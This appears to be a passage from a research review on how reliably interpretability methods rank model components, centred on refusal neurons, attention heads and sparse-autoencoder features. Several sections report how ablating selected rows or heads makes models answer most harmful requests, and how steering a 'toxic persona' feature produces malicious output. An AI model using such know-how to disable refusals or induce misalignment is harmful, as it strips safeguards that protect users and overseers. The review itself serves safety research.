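Wu and colleagues found much less stability across wordings. They identified a separate circuit for each prompt on a task where GPT-2 small has to match a verb to a singular or plural noun. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. This can be consistent with the 0.80, because two datasets with a similar mix of templates will have similar average circuits even if no single template uses the average circuit. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because the number of possible templates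 is unlimited. Their evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, but harmful requests vary far more in wording than these prompts do. Ranking components separately for each type of request, before averaging, would show whether one list can serve for all of them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) raises the related concern that a circuit may reflect accidental cues in the dataset instead of the concept.

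Better estimates can reduce sampling error, although they can't remove real differences between templates. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along a path between two inputs. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step, which gives a quantity called *conductance*:

$$\text{Cond} = \sum_k \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\big)$$

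where $M$ is the metric and $a^k$ the activation at step $k$. Suppose the path runs from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, component U has activation $t^2$ and contributes the square of its activation, and component V has activation $t$ and contributes 0.8 times its activation. Their true contributions are 1 and 0.8. With many small steps, conductance gives exactly these values, while EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.8 and so reverses the order. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, conductance produced circuits that were at least about as stable across samples of 1,000 prompts as those from EAP-IG.

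Rankings from methods that fit parameters also vary with the random seed, as the head gates of Nam and colleagues did, so these methods need to be fitted with several seeds as well as on several samples.

### Reporting intervals and tiers

Researchers can report a range of plausible ranks for each component. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, developed a method for the inputs of prediction models that needs only a table of scores, with a row for each observation and a column for each input. For a network, the rows would be prompts and the columns components. The method compares every pair of columns with a paired t-test, which takes account of scores that rise and fall together, and corrects for the number of tests. With rank 1 as the most important of $p$ components, the interval for component $j$ runs from

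$$1 + \#\{\text{components significantly above } j\} \quad\text{to}\quad p - \#\{\text{components significantly below } j\}$$

Suppose five heads score 0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.10, and the tests can't separate the middle three. The top head gets rank 1, the bottom head gets rank 5, and each of the others gets the interval 2–4. A researcher who wants to be sure of including the best two heads needs to keep the top four, because any of the middle three could be second. At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rank, so the guarantee still holds for components the researcher picks after seeing the results.

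Neuhof and Benjamini show that simply resampling the prompts and recording how each rank varies doesn't give valid intervals. One reason is that extra noise can only push the truly top-ranked component down, so its resampled ranks are biased away from 1.

The correction makes differences harder to detect in large models. With 1,000 heads there are 999,000 one-sided tests, and under the standard correction the first difference has to exceed about five standard errors to count as significant. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid most of this problem by testing only the top of the list. They compare the top-ranked input with every other input, adjusting for the fact that it was selected because it scored highest. No further correction is necessary because it has to score significantly higher than all the others. The procedure then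 tests second place, third place and so on, and stops at the first failure. A variant checks only whether the top $K$ are the right set, in any order.

The theory assumes that the scores are independent and roughly normal. Scores for heads usually come from the same prompts, so they aren't independent, but Goldwasser and Hooker found their tests valid and somewhat conservative when scores were mildly correlated. They also give a version that keeps sampling until it has verified the top $K$, using a test that allows for repeated looks at the data. Sampling can take a very long time if the components in places $K$ and $K+1$ are nearly tied, so it helps to choose a $K$ at a clear gap in the scores.

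For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum standard for calling a result stable: an average Jaccard overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. At an overlap of 0.8, two lists of equal length share about 89% of their items. Meeting this standard is no evidence of validity, since some of the most reproducible rankings in Eswar and colleagues' audit were among the worst in the deletion tests.

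## Which heads and neurons matter for refusal, and do the rankings agree?

Two rankings of a model's parts for refusal can share very few top entries and still work about equally well. The clearest evidence comes from Eswar and colleagues, who compared seven rankings of neuron rows: random order, weight magnitude, Wanda summed by row, average activation, LRP, integrated gradients, and the average of the LRP and integrated gradients ranks. They tested all seven on ordinary text and five on refusal.

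### Stable rankings that fail

Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B twice, first using 8 samples of text and then 128, and compared the results. The intact model's perplexity is 10.6.

| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Jaccard overlap of the lowest 30% | Perplexity with the lowest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, summed by row | 0.9998 | 0.981 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 0.934 | 139,874 |
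| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.756 | 98 |
| Combined | 0.945 | 0.727 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.635 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings are by far the worst at finding rows the model doesn't need. A row with large activations on eight passages will have large activations on most others, so its average stabilizes quickly whether or not later layers use the output. (The 8 samples are also among the 128, which raises every figure for stability.) These results weaken common arguments from stability, such as Behrouzi and colleagues' claim that the high overlap between their neuron lists from two sets of harmful prompts is a sign that the neurons serve harm recognition and refusal in general.

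The pattern held in all five models, which have between 377,000 and 3.5 million rows. Zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows gave perplexities between 66 and 993 with the three attribution rankings, and between 48,000 and 188 million with magnitude, Wanda and average activation. In two models, Wanda's lowest-ranked rows mattered more than its highest-ranked ones. Even with the best ranking, zeroing 30% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B reduced average accuracy on eight question-answering and language tasks from 67% to 39%, where a model that no longer works scores about 30%.

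LRP was the least stable ranking in the table and had the largest validity gap in Llama-3.1-8B, but average activation had a larger gap than LRP in three of the five models. The argument for attribution depends on the rows it ranks lowest.

On ordinary text, LRP and integrated gradients agree fairly well. Their rank correlation is 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B, and their lowest 30% of rows overlap by about 0.49, compared with 0.18 for two random lists of that size. Both correlate negatively with average activation (−0.36 and −0.44), so deleting the rows with the smallest activations tends to delete rows that attribution ranks high. Part of this negative correlation comes from a difference in depth, because attribution ranks rows in early and middle layers higher.

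Agreement between the two methods helps identify rows that can be zeroed with less damage. Zeroing the lowest 30% of the combined ranking gave a perplexity of 66, while zeroing only the rows that both methods placed in their lowest 30% gave the perplexity of 10.7 in the deletion tests. Those rows are about 20% of the model, but zeroing fewer rows doesn't explain the whole improvement, because zeroing the lowest 20% of the combined ranking gave 30. Eswar and colleagues also argue that the rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal than the combined ranking. Zeroing the rows that only LRP placed in its lowest 30% gave 28, compared with 66 for the combined ranking's lowest 30%. But given the overlap, those rows should be only about 10% of the model, and zeroing the lowest 10% of the combined ranking gives a lower perplexity, 16.

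### The refusal test

For refusal, a row ranks high if it pushes the model towards compliance more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, with a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text. If the ranking is right, zeroing the top rows should make the model refuse more. Eswar and colleagues tested LRP, integrated gradients and a random ranking on four chat models and five kinds of request: hate, crime, adult content, medical and legal. They also tested the combined ranking and average activation, but only on Llama-3.1-8B, which made 70 tests in total.

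In Llama-3.1-8B, the attribution-based edits that raised refusal of hate and crime prompts to 82–95% kept refusal of the matched harmless prompts at 8% or less. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because for each test Eswar and colleagues tried at least 36 settings and reported the one with the most refusals within limits on perplexity and on refusals of harmless prompts. They apparently chose that setting using the same 500 harmful prompts on which they reported results.

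Eswar and colleagues suggest that using the average-activation score lowered refusal because the most active rows include some that support refusal. They say refusal fell in every category, but their figures show it rising from 2.4% to 3.6% for legal requests, a difference within sampling error. *SafeNexus* (2026) still starts with activation size to find safety neurons in models that handle several kinds of input, but it then contrasts activations between conditions. The average-activation score in the audit had no such contrast, so its failure doesn't show that contrasted activations fail too.

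Eswar and colleagues also compared LRP's lists in Llama-3.1-8B with random rows matched by layer. The model refused 81% of hate prompts and 93% of crime prompts with LRP's rows, compared with 27% and 26% with random ones. The random rows lowered refusal of hate prompts below the intact model's level, so damage to those layers doesn't by itself produce refusals.

The largest difference, 77% against 0.3% for medical requests, is less convincing. Those lists contain 10% of all rows, and zeroing a random 10% in the base version of the model raised perplexity above 20,000. A model in that state probably writes nonsense, which doesn't count as refusal. LRP's selection also used a penalty to spare rows needed for ordinary text, which the random selection did not. A fairer control would draw random rows that are equally safe to delete.

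### Different rows, similar results

LRP and integrated gradients both increased refusal, even though their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3–6% in every model and category. In Llama-3.1-8B, two 13,800-row lists with 5% overlap share about 1,300 rows, compared with about 140 for random lists, so the methods detect some common signal.

Changing the ranking method could alter the list of important components much more than changing the kind of harm. In Qwen3-8B, LRP's lists for hate and crime overlapped by 0.445, while the lists for hate from LRP and integrated gradients overlapped by 0.049.

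Neither LRP nor integrated gradients consistently did better. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused after the rows chosen by each method were zeroed.

| Model | Hate | Crime | Adult | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75 / 92 | 69 / 88 | 41 / 81 | 59 / 52 | 20 / 46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80 / 94 | 81 / 98 | 41 / 77 | 51 / 72 | 33 / 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 / 84 | 91 / 84 | 49 / 54 | 74 / 58 | 48 / 54 |
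| Qwen3-8B | 96 / 91 | 97 / 91 | 88 / 95 | 67 / 66 | 50 / 55 |

Integrated gradients did better than LRP in nine of the ten tests on the two small models. On the larger models each method won five, sometimes by less than the sampling error, and in one of the wins for integrated gradients (adult content in Llama-3.1-8B) the model refused 18% of harmless prompts. Eswar and colleagues think a method does well when it favors the layers where a given model computes refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, LRP's top rows for hate are mostly in middle and late layers, while those from integrated gradients tend to be in early ones. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and checked the layers in only two models.

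They conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", meaning that many different sets of rows are each enough to increase refusal. This is a looser sense of redundancy than components backing each other up, where zeroing one set of rows would change little because the rest would take over.

A simple sum can produce the same result. Suppose 100 rows each lower the logit gap by 0.1, everything else raises it by 8.5, and the model refuses when the gap is above zero. The gap is −1.5, so the model complies. Zeroing any 16 of the rows raises the gap to 0.1, and the model refuses. Two lists of 16 rows that share only one row have an overlap of 3%, and zeroing either list makes the model refuse, although no row in either list is a backup for any other.

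Alternatively, the shared rows may account for most of the effect, and much of the rest of each list may be noise. The combined ranking, which favors rows that both methods rank fairly high, did as well as either method on hate and crime. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would help distinguish these explanations. Eswar and colleagues ran such tests for ordinary text but not for refusal.

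Whichever explanation is right, the phrase "the safety neurons" is misleading here because it implies that a model has one such set, which a good method will find. Two methods found largely different sets, and removing either one increased refusal. The rows in these lists also promote *compliance*, and Eswar and colleagues don't claim that either list is the mechanism of refusal. An accurate description would name the method, the model and the effect, such as "rows whose removal makes Llama-3.1-8B refuse more, as ranked by LRP".

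In Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% of the rows in LRP's top 1% come from the two matrices that feed the MLP neurons. Eswar and colleagues describe this as concentration in the MLPs, but a random list would average 66.7%, because those matrices contain two thirds of all the rows they ranked.

### Costs and limits of the refusal test

The edited models refused many more harmless requests that sound harmful. On a benchmark of such requests, attribution-based edits raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. After the LRP edit for adult content, Qwen3-8B refused 2.6% of the matched harmless prompts but practically all of the harmful-sounding requests, up from 60%. The top-ranked rows seem to affect how the model treats anything that resembles harm, and the matched prompts apparently looked too harmless to show this.

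The hate and crime edits lowered mathematics scores by 22 to 34 percentage points, but zeroing 0.5–1% of rows at random lowered them by 43 to 50 points. The drop from the edits therefore doesn't show that the same rows handle refusal and arithmetic.

The LRP edits for medical and legal requests zeroed 10% of the rows. Mathematics accuracy fell from 51% to zero, and accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 68% to 23%, about the level of guessing. Eswar and colleagues attribute the collapse to the number of rows these categories require, not to the ranking method. Their results for integrated gradients contradict this, because that method needed only 1% of the rows to reach refusal rates of 58% and 54%, and the multiple-choice score fell by 9 and 19 points.

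A single classifier decided what counted as a refusal, and it responds to the phrases that typically open refusals. The rankings were built from the same kind of phrases, so a model that had only learned to open its answers like refusals could be counted as refusing. Eswar and colleagues consider this unlikely because the effect carried over to a benchmark with 45 other categories of harm, but the same classifier judged those responses, so the benchmark doesn't rule out this possibility.

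### One head or many?

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues scored attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, two chat models from 2023. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, is the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities $p$ for a harmful query $q$ before and after ablating head $h$:

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(q)\,\|\,p(q;\ \text{without } h)\big)$$

Ships measures how far the probabilities move, but not in which direction. If refusal and compliance are the only outcomes, a head whose ablation lowers the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.6 scores 0.23, and one whose ablation raises it to 0.99 scores 0.14. Zhou and colleagues assume that any change is a move away from refusal, but later work suggests that this assumption is unreliable. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a refusal probe to score heads in reasoning models and found a small group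 that works against refusal.

Ablating the highest-scoring head for each query raised the average share of harmful requests answered by Llama-2-7b-chat across three datasets from 0.04 to 0.64. (One passage in the paper prints 0.064, but 0.64 matches the sixteenfold increase reported in the abstract.) In Vicuna, the share rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Most of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat had almost no effect when ablated individually.

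The result depended heavily on the type of ablation. One type makes a head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it still writes a vector, but one that blends them all. The other shrinks the head's output almost to zero. When heads were chosen for a whole dataset, the first type raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 0.63 to 0.68, and the second by at most 0.02. The two types' lists of the ten most important heads barely overlapped.

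Zhou and colleagues infer that these heads matter because they extract information about harm, and that other parameters may make up for a missing output. But shrinking a head's output also removes the information it extracted. If other heads can replace that information when the output is shrunk, they should also be able to replace it when the output is a blended vector, unless the blended vector gives later layers false information. Li and Janson call this spoofing, and it would mean that the large effect overstates how much the model relies on the head. The evidence doesn't settle this, partly because Zhou and colleagues seem to have tested each type of ablation on the heads from its own ranking.

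To score heads over a whole dataset, Zhou and colleagues collected the final-layer activations for all the harmful prompts, found the main directions in which they vary, and measured how far ablating a head rotated those directions. Their search method, Sahara, builds a group by repeatedly adding the head that increases the rotation most. On one dataset, the rise in harmful answers was 0.63 with one head and 0.72 with three, but fell to 0.66 with five because larger groups made the model produce nonsense. Most of the effect came from the first head, so this is weak evidence that the heads work as a group. Both scores avoid generating full responses, which cut the computation from an estimated 850 GPU-hours to 6.

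When they put the base model's attention weights back into the chat model, it remained about as safe as before, which suggests that refusal training doesn't create these heads from scratch. The two chat models, which share a base model, also had many of the same top heads.

### Heads ranked by what they write

A different ranking uses the refusal direction, which Andy Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. It is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, at one chosen layer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scored each head by the size of its output along this direction $r$:

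$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\|r\|}$$

where $o_h$ is what the head writes at the last token of the prompt. This is a direct contribution, with the direction $r$ in place of a difference between two tokens. The absolute value again mixes heads that support refusal with heads that oppose it.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the top heads were largely the same across 50 harmful prompts and lay mainly in the middle and upper layers. Huang and colleagues note that the heads Sahara found lay mainly in early layers. The results don't conflict, because only Sahara's score includes a head's effects through later layers.

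Two other studies mostly fit this account. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) selected heads by how strongly they attend to an empty reasoning section when the prompt is harmful. The most influential heads were in lower layers, and removing them reduced refusal more than removing random heads did. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) ranked heads by their output along a direction shared by both kinds of refusal. The top heads were in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen models, but were spread over early and middle layers in Gemma. In all three, ablating the top five heads reduced activation along that direction more than ablating random heads did.

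### High overlap in refusal steering

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) appear to find agreement, in contrast to the disagreement between LRP and integrated gradients. They studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it more or less likely to refuse. They obtained the vectors by three methods and used integrated gradients to rank the connections that carry each vector's effect through the later layers. In three models, 8% to 11% of those connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect.

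The connections for different vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, although the vectors were not very similar (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42). Cheng and colleagues also found that one vector's circuit accounted for most of another vector's effect, while random circuits twice as large accounted for less than 10%.

The agreement among these results answers a different question, because Cheng and colleagues changed the steering vector and kept the importance measure, while Eswar and colleagues changed the importance measure. If Cheng and colleagues had used LRP, they might have found quite different connections. They also added all the vectors at the same layer of a given model, and they traced the effect of steering, which need not follow the same path as an ordinary refusal.

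Their overlap figure is also higher than the Jaccard overlap would be, because it divides the number of shared connections by the size of the smaller list. For lists of equal length, 90% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.82. If one list is contained in another four times as long, their measure gives 100%, while the Jaccard overlap is 0.25. Other details of the comparison, such as how ties are broken, can matter even more. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), which isn't about refusal, the top-ten lists of heads from two versions of a model overlapped by 0.67. Many heads had tied scores, and breaking the ties at random cut the overlap to 0.03.

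Cheng and colleagues also found that where the heads attend hardly matters for steering. Holding all attention patterns at their unsteered values weakened steering by an average of 8.8%, while doing the same to the content that heads copy weakened it by 64%. Zhou and colleagues, in contrast, found a larger effect from changing where a head attends. The results may differ because a steering vector supplies the refusal signal directly, so the model no longer has to find the harmful words in the prompt.

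### How concentrated is refusal?

Researchers describe refusal both as concentrated in a few components and as spread across the network. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that safety relies on less than 1% of a model's parameters. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Jianhui Chen and colleagues in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of safety behavior. Those neurons overlapped significantly with neurons for helpfulness. By contrast, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) concludes that many heads write the refusal signal. The top ten heads account for 45% of the heads' harm-specific contribution, and the top 67 account for 80%. MLPs supply 38% of what the model writes at the point of decision.

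Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measure the effect of removing a component, while others measure its share of the refusal signal. In the last of these studies, the leading head provides 11.7% of the heads' total. Suppose that total is 10 and the model refuses only if it is at least 9. Removing that head lowers the total to 8.83, so the model no longer refuses. The head would therefore rank as critical in an ablation study, even though 88% of the signal comes from other heads.

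The choice of unit also matters. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) learned which components of Llama-3.1-8B to switch off to make refusal fail while keeping as much of the rest on as possible. The intact model answered 0.8% of the harmful test requests.

| Components considered | Share switched off | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron rows | 0.32% | 96.1% |
| Attention heads | 8.89% | 60.2% |
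| Both | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of rows | 96.9% |

Refusal looks highly concentrated when measured by rows and much less so when measured by heads, but 0.32% of the rows is several thousand rows, while 8.89% of the heads is 91 heads. Percentages of parameters are even harder to compare. Zhou and colleagues describe changing one head as modifying 0.006% of the parameters, but one head is about 0.1% of the heads.

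Yu and colleagues also report that a small circuit is sufficient for safety. With 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the rows active, the model gave no harmful answers. But a network that has lost about 99% of its components may be unable to answer anything coherently, in which case it would also give no harmful answers. A test of sufficiency would have to show that the circuit refuses harmful requests in readable text and doesn't refuse harmless ones.

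How much refusal depends on a few heads may also vary with training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on refusals while switching off a random half of the attention heads at each step, so that refusal would not rely on a small group of heads. Afterwards, ablating the top-ranked heads raised the rate of harmful answers much more gradually. Jailbreak success rates, which had ranged from 38% to 100%, mostly fell to 4% or less, although one jailbreak still succeeded 21% of the time against Qwen2-7B. Refusal of harmless requests barely changed. The main comparison is with the original models, which had no extra safety training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of switching off heads.

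## Do rankings of learned features agree better?

Researchers hoped that features learned by a sparse autoencoder would be easier to rank than attention heads or neurons, because each feature is supposed to represent one concept. So far, different measures still rank different features highest, and the autoencoder introduces additional problems.

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features' directions. To set the weights $a_j$, it first gives every feature a score $p_j$, and a selection rule then decides which features are active. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest positive scores:

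$$a_j = \begin{cases} p_j & \text{if } p_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest positive scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The set of learned directions is called a dictionary. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active at each token.

Because so few features are active at once, two picked at random will rarely be active together, so their correlation should be near zero. That would remove much of the difficulty that correlated predictors cause in statistics. But the directions of millions of features can't all be at right angles in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so some must overlap.

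### Ranking by change after harmful fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject, such as health or car maintenance, can give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the features responsible in GPT-4o. They ranked all 2.1 million features by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, and measured how often the answers became malicious.

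The strongest feature for steering ranked tenth by activation change. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature because it responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. The other nine of the ten strongest ranked 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. The top tens by activation change and by steering therefore share one feature, a Jaccard overlap of 0.05. Activation change was a useful first filter, but testing only its top ten would have missed nine of the ten strongest features for steering.

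The ranks also depended on the prompts. When Wang and colleagues measured the change on the fine-tuning data instead, the four strongest features stayed in the top 100, but two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000. The choice of behavior metric mattered too. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors.

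The June study ranked features only by how much their activation increased, so it missed features that fine-tuning had weakened. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Strengthening the feature that fell most, which comes last in a ranking by increase, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, a larger effect than any other feature had. This feature is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

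The ten features that best restored good behavior ranked anywhere from first to 950th by size of decrease, so others may well lie beyond the cutoff of 1,000. Weakening one of these features rarely made the original model malicious. OpenAI concludes that they protect against misalignment, whereas the persona features drive it. Redundancy would produce the same asymmetry. If several features each support helpful behavior, strengthening one can restore it, while weakening one changes little.

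### Ranking by attribution

The features that change most don't necessarily cause the behavior, and measuring the change requires a second model for comparison. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used attribution instead. They sampled good and bad completions of the same prompts from one model. For each feature, they estimated how much mean-ablating it would lower the probability of the bad completion, then subtracted the corresponding estimate for the good completion.

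They tried this on a model with emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs of completions, and on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the model towards or away from the behavior than the top 100 by activation change did, and the average effect was larger.

The same feature came first by attribution in both cases. It responds to emotionally charged political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the provocative feature. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%, more than steering with any other feature on either list. These are presumably percentage points, since the model had shown no misalignment before steering. Because the feature strongly affects both behaviors, an auditor who saw it at the top of a list couldn't tell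 which of the two problems the model had.

Attribution and steering also measure different things. Attribution estimates which features did contribute to a completion, so a feature has to be active to score well, while steering tests which features could produce the behavior if someone turned them up. A second difference comes from averaging. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that attribution for ablation adds a covariance, which can have either sign, to a term based on average activation. In the simplest case, with activation $a$ and gradient $g$,

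$$\mathbb{E}[a g] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \text{Cov}(a, g)$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1 on half of the prompts, and an activation of 0 and a gradient of −1 on the rest. The average gradient is zero, so turning the feature up slightly on every prompt has no average effect. Yet its attribution, the average of activation times gradient, is 1, and all of it comes from the covariance between activation and gradient. With zero ablation, this covariance was larger than the other term, the product of the average activation and the average gradient, for a substantial share of the features tested.

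Probe weights were worse at predicting the size of an effect. For the active features with the largest weights, the weight was typically more than 100 times the measured effect of a small steering step. Selecting features by their effect on the model's output seems to work better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), choosing features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token markedly improved steering in all three models tested.

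### Which features cause refusal?

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared four ways to find refusal features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected features by the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts, by the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and the refusal direction, by attribution, and by attribution applied only to features close to the refusal direction. They then changed the selected features and measured the effect on refusal.

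The combined method worked well on both models. Similarity alone worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, probably because it favored features near the layer that supplied the refusal direction. Attribution alone did poorly, and in Gemma many of its top features were about creativity or programming syntax.

The weak result for attribution may differ from OpenAI's because the two studies used different behavior metrics. Dupre la Tour and Mossing scored features by the probability of whole completions. Yeo and colleagues used the probabilities of two opening tokens, and they blame this metric for the irrelevant features. Restricting the candidates to features near the refusal direction compensates for a poor metric, but it rules out any refusal feature that points in a different direction.

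The rankings can also be compared by the side effects of intervening on the features they select. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics and science questions after the intervention.

| Ranking | Gemma, mathematics | Gemma, science | Llama, mathematics | Llama, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.2 | 73.7 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Activation difference | 23.2 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 78.9 |
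| Similarity to refusal direction | 57.6 | 72.1 | 84.3 | 77.8 |
| Attribution | 60.0 | 73.8 | 85.5 | 79.2 |
| Combined | 60.1 | 72.9 | 84.2 | 77.6 |

Activation difference did a lot of damage in Gemma and little in Llama. Yeo and colleagues say that the combined method had the smallest drop everywhere except on Llama's science questions, but attribution alone had a smaller drop in three of the four columns. This is weak evidence in attribution's favor, because features that barely affect refusal may barely affect anything else.

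They also found that harm and refusal have partly separate features, and that the harm features act on the refusal features. Suppressing the features specific to one kind of harm lowered the activity of the general refusal features by about half in both models. Suppressing a random set 100 times larger lowered it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Dividing credit along a causal chain is therefore a problem for features as well as heads.

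In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied a different kind of refusal, in which Qwen3-1.7B declines a factual question it can't answer. Kazei ranked 32,768 features by how strongly the refusal direction activates them, by how closely their own directions align with it, and by how much more active they are on refusals than on wrong answers. Only one feature was in the top eight of all three rankings. Steering with it changed the first token to a refusal opening on all 30 test questions, though other steering along the same axis led to a full refusal only about a third of the time. A different feature best distinguished refusals from wrong answers, but Kazei didn't test its causal effect. Agreement between the rankings did identify a feature with a causal effect, but the test covers one small model and provides little evidence about the features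 on which the rankings disagreed.

### Features that are silent until others are removed

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched the same Gemma and Llama models for sets of features that change refusal when ablated together. They found 110 such features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Of these, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on prompts where they had seemed critical. When the researchers left the inactive features out, the ablation no longer worked on many prompts, so those features evidently mattered.

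Average activation, single zero ablation, and attribution with a zero baseline all give an inactive feature a score of exactly zero, so they can agree perfectly and still miss it. Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features causes the inactive ones to switch on and compensate, as backup heads do.

The evidence for backups is weaker in Llama than in Gemma. In Llama, 74% of the silent features switched on at special tokens, about 97% of them at the marker that opens the text. A token's activations in these models depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the opening marker are the same for every prompt, harmful or not. A feature that switches on there therefore can't be taking over the detection of harm. It may still influence refusal, because activations at later tokens can depend on those at the marker, but its activation could equally be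 a side effect of disturbing the model. In Gemma, the silent features switched on at many different tokens. Strengthening them at the opening marker led Gemma to call meditation harmful and, at higher strengths, to refuse to discuss it. In Llama, the same test produced little more than a stray "no".

Prakash and colleagues also compared a linear probe with a model that includes interactions between pairs of features. The features with the largest probe weights changed refusal on only 101 of 861 prompts, far fewer than the features selected with the interaction model did. The researchers take this as evidence that refusal features interact nonlinearly. However, the interaction model selected features by their similarity to ones already known to affect refusal, while the probe didn't use this information.

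### Massive activations

Transformers often produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest, concentrated in certain dimensions and at certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations along a single direction. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on each of ten models, changing only the random seed, and ranked features by how much zeroing each one raised the model's loss.

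In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in an autoencoder trained with another seed, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features picked at random. The top-ranked features were therefore less reproducible than the rest of the dictionary, although importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation of 0.11 to 0.19 across all features.

This happens because an autoencoder can rebuild one dominant direction in many ways. Suppose it must produce the vector $(6, 0)$. One feature with direction $(1, 0)$ and activation 6 does this. So do two features with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ and activations of 5 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions are equally good under TopK as long as they fit within $k$ features, so different seeds can learn different ones. Ablating one feature of the pair leaves $(3, -4)$, which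 contains a large component that was never in the activation. The measured damage is then mostly what Li and Janson call spoofing. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in four models, where removing only the parts outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

Excluding features that point even slightly along the dominant direction removes at most 4% of the dictionary. In GPT-2, this exclusion cut the mean effect of ablating one of the top 50 features from 0.0966 to 0.0130, and 77.5% of the new top 50 had a match in a training run with another seed. So about 87% of the apparent importance at the top of the list came from features that mostly exist in only one training run. Adding a penalty on the total size of the activations to the training objective also helps. The penalty favors the single feature in the example (6 against 10), and in GPT-2 it raised the share of the top 50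 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%.

A stable ranking can still be wrong, so the behavioral test is better evidence for the correction. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" using five features chosen from each top 50. With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After the exclusion, it worked 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time, so the rankings for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B were still nearly useless for the task.

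The distortion depends on the model and the replacement value. Without any correction, 87% of the top 50 features recurred in Gemma-2-2B and 56% in Llama-3.1-8B. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activation with random values from its own distribution, and only where it was active, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without the exclusion, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Llama's massive activations occur mainly at the marker that begins the text, where the silent features of Prakash and colleagues also became active. This may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different autoencoders, but it is another reason to doubt that those features are backups.

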